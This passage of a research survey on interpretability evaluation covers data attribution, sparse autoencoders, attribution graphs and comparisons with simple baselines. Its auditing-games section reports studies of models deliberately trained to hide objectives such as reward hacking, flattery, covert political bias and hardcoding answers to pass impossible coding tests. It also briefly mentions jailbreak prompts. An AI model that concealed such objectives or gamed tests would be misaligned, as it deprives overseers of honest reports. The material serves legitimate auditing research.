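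A year later, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in the inverse-Hessian approximation and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they objected that a change in a language model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. These results are compatible with the findings about EK-FAC, which can approximate the PBRF closely without being useful for a given task.

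### Predicting the effect of many examples at once

Removing a single example from a large dataset changes so little that random variation can hide the effect. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test with larger changes, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, train models on each, and record the output *f* for a test example. An attribution method predicts each output by adding up its scores $\tau_i$ for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the real outputs and the predictions, averaged over test examples:

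$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^m,\; \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^m\Bigr)$$

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 half-size subsets of the data. The best earlier method, datamodels, fits its scores directly to the results of such training runs, but it needed up to 300,000 runs for one dataset of small photographs.

Their own method, TRAK, needs far fewer. It represents each training example by the gradient of the model's output, compresses that gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, and uses these as the inputs to a logistic regression. It then applies a known, accurate formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, and averages the results over several trained models. TRAK did clearly better than influence functions and about as well as datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the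 datamodels' computation on average. The comparison put influence functions at a disadvantage, because Park and colleagues computed them only for the last layer. With more layers, the calculation diverged or ran out of memory.

Park and colleagues also tried to trace the facts a language model knew to their sources in its training data. A simple text search was better than TRAK at finding the passages that stated a fact. But retraining the model without the passages TRAK chose damaged its knowledge of the facts more than retraining it without the passages the benchmark listed as correct. Only retraining could show that the passages that look like the source of a fact may not be the ones the model learned it from.

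On the photographs, TRAK's LDS was about 0.36 with 100 models. A perfect method would score 1 only if the measured outputs contained no noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the LDS by the expected output over all the randomness of training, which an average over five models only approximates. If the noise left after averaging were as large as the real differences between subsets, a perfect method would score only about 0.7.

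Adding up scores can also give the wrong total for a group, even when the score for each example is exact. In the example of the mean, removing the 4 changes nothing and removing the 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) attributes this limitation in influence functions to their first-order approximation and proposes a version that includes interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes predictions directly for whole subsets, which preserves joint effects that individual scores can lose.

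### Differentiating through a training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) returned to the original idea of a derivative but removed most of the approximations. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on each example's weight, and then computes the exact derivative of the output through every step of training. This avoids the inverse Hessian and does not require training to reach a minimum. The only approximation left is the linear extrapolation from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight to its complete removal.

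The paper's title calls MAGIC "near-optimal", and the paper's results have held up in a replication. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces an open-source library for data attribution, repeated an experiment with GPT-2 using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. The LDS values for MAGIC and EK-FAC were both comparable to their published figures.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the weight of an example lead to small, regular changes in the result. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe. MAGIC also requires access to the full training run, which outsiders rarely have. Other researchers have therefore kept improving estimates that start from a finished model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many sets of parameters near the trained ones instead of inverting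 the Hessian. This approach matches the best classical estimates and scales to models with billions of parameters.

Fixing the starting point and data order changes the question again. MAGIC estimates what would have happened in one run, while Park and colleagues' test concerns the average over many. The single-run estimate suits an auditor investigating a specific model, and the average suits a developer choosing data for the next one. An estimate can predict one well and the other badly. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, lists sensitivity to the randomness of retraining and a tendency to miss group effects among the theoretical reasons to doubt them for language models.

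### Retraining as a test of saliency maps

Hooker and colleagues (2018) applied retraining to saliency maps in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers had often tested a map by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far accuracy fell. But a network may fail on a damaged image simply because it was never trained on such images. The paper's test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the deleted pixels were not essential to the task.

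Several popular methods did badly in a ROAR test on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which also passes the random-weights control, did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies the formal conditions its supporters cite.

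ROAR provides weaker evidence about saliency maps than retraining does about data attribution. An influence estimate predicts the result of training, so retraining tests it directly, whereas a saliency map explains a finished network and ROAR trains a new one. If an image contains two equally good clues and the original network used only one, a correct map will highlight that one, but the new network can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant clues are removed.

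*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is biased towards blurry maps. This is probably because deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours from which a new network can infer what is missing, while deleting a solid patch does not. In the 2021 comparison, for example, the researchers' own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM until they smoothed its maps, which brought the two roughly level without adding any information about the network.

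## What dictionaries of features leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce a model's activations, so researchers can check it by subtracting its reconstruction from the original activation. The difference is called the residual, or dark matter. This residual is distinct from the residual stream, to which a transformer's layers add their outputs.

### How an SAE chooses its latents

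An SAE turns an activation vector *x* into a list of latent strengths *z*, and then turns *z* into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one latent's direction. If the directions have length 1, the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$.

Suppose *x* = (3, 4), λ = 1, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table compares three ways to describe *x*.

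| Latent strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours one latent over two, as intended. It also favours a strength of 4.5 over 5, so the best solution leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.4) even though the dictionary could reproduce *x* perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this shrinkage with the TopK design, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents. TopK still leaves a residual whenever *k* latents are too few to describe an activation.

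### Why the first dictionaries impressed people

If networks store concepts as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then recovering them is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to this problem and found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons.

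*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is important evidence that the model used the latent, because readable latents also appear in networks with random weights. When Anthropic announced the paper, it described the work as "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand".

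*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on large models by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. The dictionaries included latents for famous people, security flaws in code, and sycophantic praise. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text. The software developer Simon Willison called the results "big advances" in a blog entry of 21 May 2024. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no list of concepts in advance, so it could in principle reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

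Both papers also gave reasons for caution. Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed examples for ease of analysis and found no satisfactory measure of an SAE's quality. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Small on one scale and large on another

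A residual could be large and still not matter, if it contained only things the model ignores. To find out, researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the model continue, and measure its loss. For a language model, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. They have often reported the result as a share of loss recovered:

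$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting all the activations at that layer to zero. This degrades the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and by this measure it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They also estimated that training a language model from scratch to the same loss would take 10% of the computation OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

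In a 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq argued that few people outside the field realised how much a model's performance suffers when reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replace its activations. Each further reduction in a good model's loss takes far more computation than the last, so a small increase can undo most of its training. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs left a model equivalent to one trained with 1–10% of the original computation, or less. This estimate was for an SAE at one layer, and studying circuits requires SAEs at several.

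One of the replies gave an example in which the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with zeros is 13. The share of the loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%, but the typical probability that the model gives to the right token falls from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 20.

Others who replied mostly agreed, with two reservations. Converting a loss into an amount of computation requires an accurate scaling curve for that family of models, which is hard to get. And an SAE might be useful despite a large loss, so one commenter preferred to judge SAEs on practical tasks, against simpler alternatives such as probes. Another reply pointed out that a small part of a large model's machinery may be enough to predict most common tokens, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of what GPT-4 knows.

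### What is in the residual

Larger dictionaries leave smaller residuals, but there may be a limit. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error followed a much better-fitting curve if they included a constant, *e*:

$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{\beta} + e$$

Here *n* is the number of latents and β is negative, so as the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and *e* remains. They suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise.

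Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residuals of 329 SAEs for models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the residual from the activation, and so split it into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + \text{nonlinear error}$$

A concept missing from the dictionary produces error that is a linear function of the activation. If the activation is *x* = (3, 4) and the dictionary has only the direction (1, 0), a perfect fit along that direction leaves a residual of (0, 4). The matrix that sets the first number to zero and keeps the second maps every activation to its residual.

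The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the SAE. The residual's size was easier to predict, with a linear probe typically explaining 70–95% of the variation in its square. This is surprising if one expects the residual to be random, but the residual is still not understood, because *B* supplies the missing numbers but no interpretation of them.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part and left the nonlinear part roughly constant when the number of active latents stayed the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

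Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part does not consist of concepts that a bigger dictionary would capture. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are too small to settle the question. There is stronger evidence that the nonlinear part is not pure noise, because adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, and noise that the model ignored would not have done so.

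They also describe an earlier dispute about how much damage the residual does. In 2024, Gurnee reported that SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies found that this gap disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation toward another. SAE errors may therefore do no more harm than other changes in directions where activations normally vary.

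Engels and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the nonlinear part. The first kept the dictionary but used a slower search to choose the latents for each activation. This cut the total unexplained variation by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of latents is probably not its main cause. The second predicted the error using SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model, which explained up to about 10% of the whole residual.

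*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adapts the language model to the SAE. The adapted model may perform better when reconstructions replace its activations, but it is no longer quite the model that researchers set out to explain. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B still left a substantial residual, about 15% of the variation. Loss recovered relative to zeros, the flattering measure, is also still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which saves memory by restricting each latent to a fixed subset of the activations, reports it alongside the relative size of the residual.

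### Latents that depend on the dictionary

The part that an SAE does reconstruct can also mislead, because the penalty favours short descriptions even when they don't match the network's own concepts. Suppose a network represents "US city" as (1, 0) and New York as (1, 1), which is "US city" plus something specific to New York. Two latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe New York perfectly, each with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent along (1, 1)/√2 can do the same with a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a New York latent that includes "US city", and the "US city" latent stays off when the text mentions New York.

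Chanin and colleagues studied this defect, called feature absorption, in 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical result as a latent for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Anyone who used it to detect US cities would miss the two most famous ones. Reading the passages that activate it most would not reveal the gap, since they would all be about US cities.

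Leask and colleagues (2025) raised another problem in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. A canonical set would be a single list of basic units that did not depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary. But larger dictionaries split existing latents into narrower ones as well as adding missing concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found that each latent was active on only some of them. Larger dictionaries seemed to produce narrower latents. The number of units the model appears to have for saying "during" thus depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

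Even with the size fixed, Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025, SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if their random starting weights differ. A distinctive concept such as Arabic script can still recur in many dictionaries, while less distinctive ones do not. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found a latent in its dictionary whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of their Arabic latent. A latent that reappears from several random starts is a safer basis for a claim than one that appears once.

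### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues accepted that their dictionary would be incomplete and designed a method that shows where the gaps are. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, they build an attribution graph as follows:

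1. Run the original model and record each MLP output *y* and the pattern of attention.
2. Compute the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat{y}$ and store the difference, $e = y - \hat{y}$.
3. Replace each MLP with its latents plus *e*, and hold the attention pattern fixed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each latent, input token and error *e* to each later latent or output it affects, with a weight for the size of the effect.
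5. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer.

An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, so the explanation stops there. In one representative graph for an 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

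*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention on the original model is much better evidence than the graph alone, because a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations by a different mechanism.

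Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The residual is one reason the share is so low. Another is that the method holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attends where it does. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

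In other cases, almost everything is left in the residual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with erratic capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They point out that a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data. Using neurons instead would avoid this problem, since a complete list of them leaves no residual, but a list short enough to read would still leave something out.

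## Practical tasks and human subjects: comparison with simple baselines

An explanation can describe a network correctly and still be useless. In the film-review network from the first section, neuron B is active exactly when a review contains both "great" and "not". A website could flag such reviews without error by reading neuron B, but searching for the two words would be just as accurate and wouldn't require the network. Conversely, an SAE that leaves part of a model's activations unexplained might still be the best tool for some job.

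Comparing a method with a baseline on a practical task can settle such questions, but only if the baseline is strong. Beating a weak baseline may only show that nobody tried hard to improve it. Several apparent successes of SAEs shrank or disappeared once someone tried hard to improve the baselines.

### Detecting a concept in new conditions

A plain probe uses every coordinate of an activation, so it can learn accidental features of its training data along with the intended ones. If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should learn fewer accidental features and work better on unfamiliar inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in a March 2025 post by trying to detect harmful user requests.

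They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those asking for the number of words in a harmful request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

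Plain probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse on an SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

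The scores slightly understate what the SAEs contributed. By inspecting latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the plain probes. The cleaning may partly explain why these probes performed so much better on new data than those in *False Sense of Security*, which had learned the style of their datasets.

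In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the model's activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAEs are a useful addition to a researcher's tools, the test score should rise.

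With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts.

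### Gains that better baselines removed

At several points, Kantamneni and colleagues thought they had found an advantage for SAEs. Their probes used only the last token of each prompt. When they let SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share of datasets on which SAEs beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were still using only the last token. The researchers therefore built a plain probe that could also use the whole prompt:

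$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. The learned vector *q* determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector *v* is used to detect the property. With this probe among the baselines, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline also explains why Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That baseline used the highest value of each coordinate of the model's activations, which works poorly because individual coordinates need not be meaningful. The 2024 study also used only one dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs.

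SAEs also seemed to be good at exposing faulty data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two groups fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end with a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over other text and looking at what activated it most.

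A single latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many of the labels in a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, they rejected 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote and the original label disagreed.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind result doesn't test whether SAEs find a model's concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not make a probe generalise better. That depends on whether classifiers benefit from using only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested the SAEs had missed the right concept. Smith and colleagues had already said they were unsure whether an ideal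 SAE should do better. The experiments are therefore good evidence that SAEs are a poor way to build a classifier, and weaker evidence that their latents misdescribe the model. They still contributed to DeepMind's decision to put less work into SAEs.

### Steering a model and removing a bias

Researchers steer a model by changing its activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and for detecting concepts. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

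A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (*c*), following the user's instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that fluently praises the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

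| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
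| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than adjusting an SAE latent. Prompting was a demanding baseline because developers train such models to follow instructions. But SAEs also did worse than using the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which takes little computation. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept therefore doesn't necessarily steer the model toward it, just as the layer where tracing finds a fact isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

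Word counts did nearly as well as the best detectors, so the artificial texts were easy to tell apart. The detection scores may therefore not carry over to subtler concepts. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many published labels were wrong or that better latents existed. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' failure, though better-chosen latents did not improve steering.

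Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels of SAE latents. They matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting. The comparison favours SAEs because they kept only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues had sampled their concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for the concept a user wants. Their procedure also needs labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they can be trained without it.

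SHIFT, introduced by Marks, Rager and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), uses SAEs to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. Its main test used short biographies of nurses and professors. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so a probe trained on that data was only 63% accurate on data without the correlation. The researchers found the latents that most affected the probe, read what activated each one, and deleted those related to gender. After further training, accuracy reached 93%, the same as for a probe trained on unbiased data.

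*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. Without an SAE, this gave 93.7% accuracy at an earlier layer of the model than SHIFT used, but only 86.5% at SHIFT's own layer. Anyone who wanted an unbiased classifier could still have used the earlier layer.

The post also shows that much of SHIFT's success came from latents that represent individual words. Deleting only the ten latents at the model's input layer gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for deleting all 55 before any further training. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. SHIFT may have succeeded only because it was roughly equivalent to deleting the words.

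### What pictures tell people

Some methods produce explanations for people to look at, so the practical test is whether people understand a network better after seeing them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on synthetic images from feature visualisation. They used Inception V1, the network used for many of the best-known visualisations. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

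Ten people took part in the first experiment, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same feature map. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they got right. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same pattern, and experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with synthetic images and 73% of the time with photographs.

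The correct answers came from the network's own activations, so an image that misrepresented the feature map would have lowered people's scores. The test therefore avoids the problem with random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg described. Synthetic images carry information about the network, but photographs that activate a unit are easier to collect than synthetic images are to generate, and they were more informative to people.

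Photographs had the advantage of resembling the images people had to judge. Borowski and colleagues also made the task easy by choosing test photographs that activated the feature map very strongly or very weakly, so the scores don't show how well people understand its response to typical images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a different task, inspired by counterfactual questions, and found smaller effects. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, which was not significantly better than with photographs or even blurred images. All three kinds of image helped only slightly compared with no reference images.

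Most other user studies have tested explanations of a model's final decision. Borowski and colleagues reviewed these studies in 2020 and found that those in which explanations helped people slightly outnumbered those with inconclusive or negative results.

### Auditing games

Auditing is harder because the investigators do not know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

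The teams' success does not show which tools were responsible for it. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in the game, and concluded that understanding a model's training data requires interpretability less often than it had seemed. This doesn't contradict the SAE findings, but it makes them weaker evidence that auditors need SAEs.

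People cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The four versions differed in how the model was trained to show the behaviour and to hide it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

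The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it only chatted with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings and had the target model continue them as plain text, without the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. For the models whose training made them hardest to audit, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

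SAEs did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight with an SAE, whose latents led it to ask about government policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times, and two of those tools did not use the model's activations.

In another case, the agent did not follow up on relevant latents. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its active latents concerned the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

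### Whether SAEs are better for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of the failures were on tasks where the researcher must name the concept in advance, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model talk about a bridge. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe, or put it in a prompt. SAEs, unlike probes and prompts, can list concepts that the researcher has not thought of.

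Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues on why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

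Peng and colleagues also cite Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the next line. Intervention experiments supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme.

An SAE's defects also do less harm when it is used for discovery. A latent for US cities that misses New York is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that US cities matter. The researcher can then label the texts for that concept directly and test the idea without the SAE, and a false lead will fail that test.

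This argument explains much of the record, including the results on detection and steering and the DeepMind team's experience that SAEs were poor classifiers but quickly exposed the question marks in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues add that an SAE probe can reveal several separate patterns, while an ordinary classifier points to only one broad pattern.

But even where the usual baselines cannot compete, another method may do better than SAEs. The headline study compared SAEs with other discovery methods, but it examined headlines rather than the workings of a neural network. For the rhyming example, Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another method. When researchers have compared methods for discovering faults in data or models, simpler ones have often done as well as SAEs. Ordinary classifiers found the punctuation problem, and semantic search did well in the auditing game.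 *AuditBench*, the most direct test of discovery in a language model, showed little benefit from SAEs. Peng and colleagues' explanation of why SAEs do worse on known concepts is therefore more convincing than their case that SAEs do better on unknown ones.

The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out the use of interpretability that Marks considers most valuable, where overseers know which concept worries them but have no examples that isolate it. For example, they might want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe, when the two have always matched in the available data. A probe trained on that data could not distinguish between them, but someone reading the latents might. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems and most of the rest to cases like this.

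SHIFT was meant to demonstrate this use, but the biographies proved too easy a test. Similar methods have since given promising results on more complex data. But according to the post about SHIFT, no known study had used them to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as telling users what is correct and telling them what they want to hear.

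## Theorems on what explanations can establish

When an experiment shows that a method failed on the networks tested, the method's supporters can reply that the next version will do better. An impossibility proof applies to every method that meets its conditions, including methods nobody has invented yet. It also shows which condition a new method would have to drop to avoid the problem.

### Why SHAP can mislead about small changes

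A loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would help wants to know how the model's output changes near her current income. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attribution scores can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs *X*:

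$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

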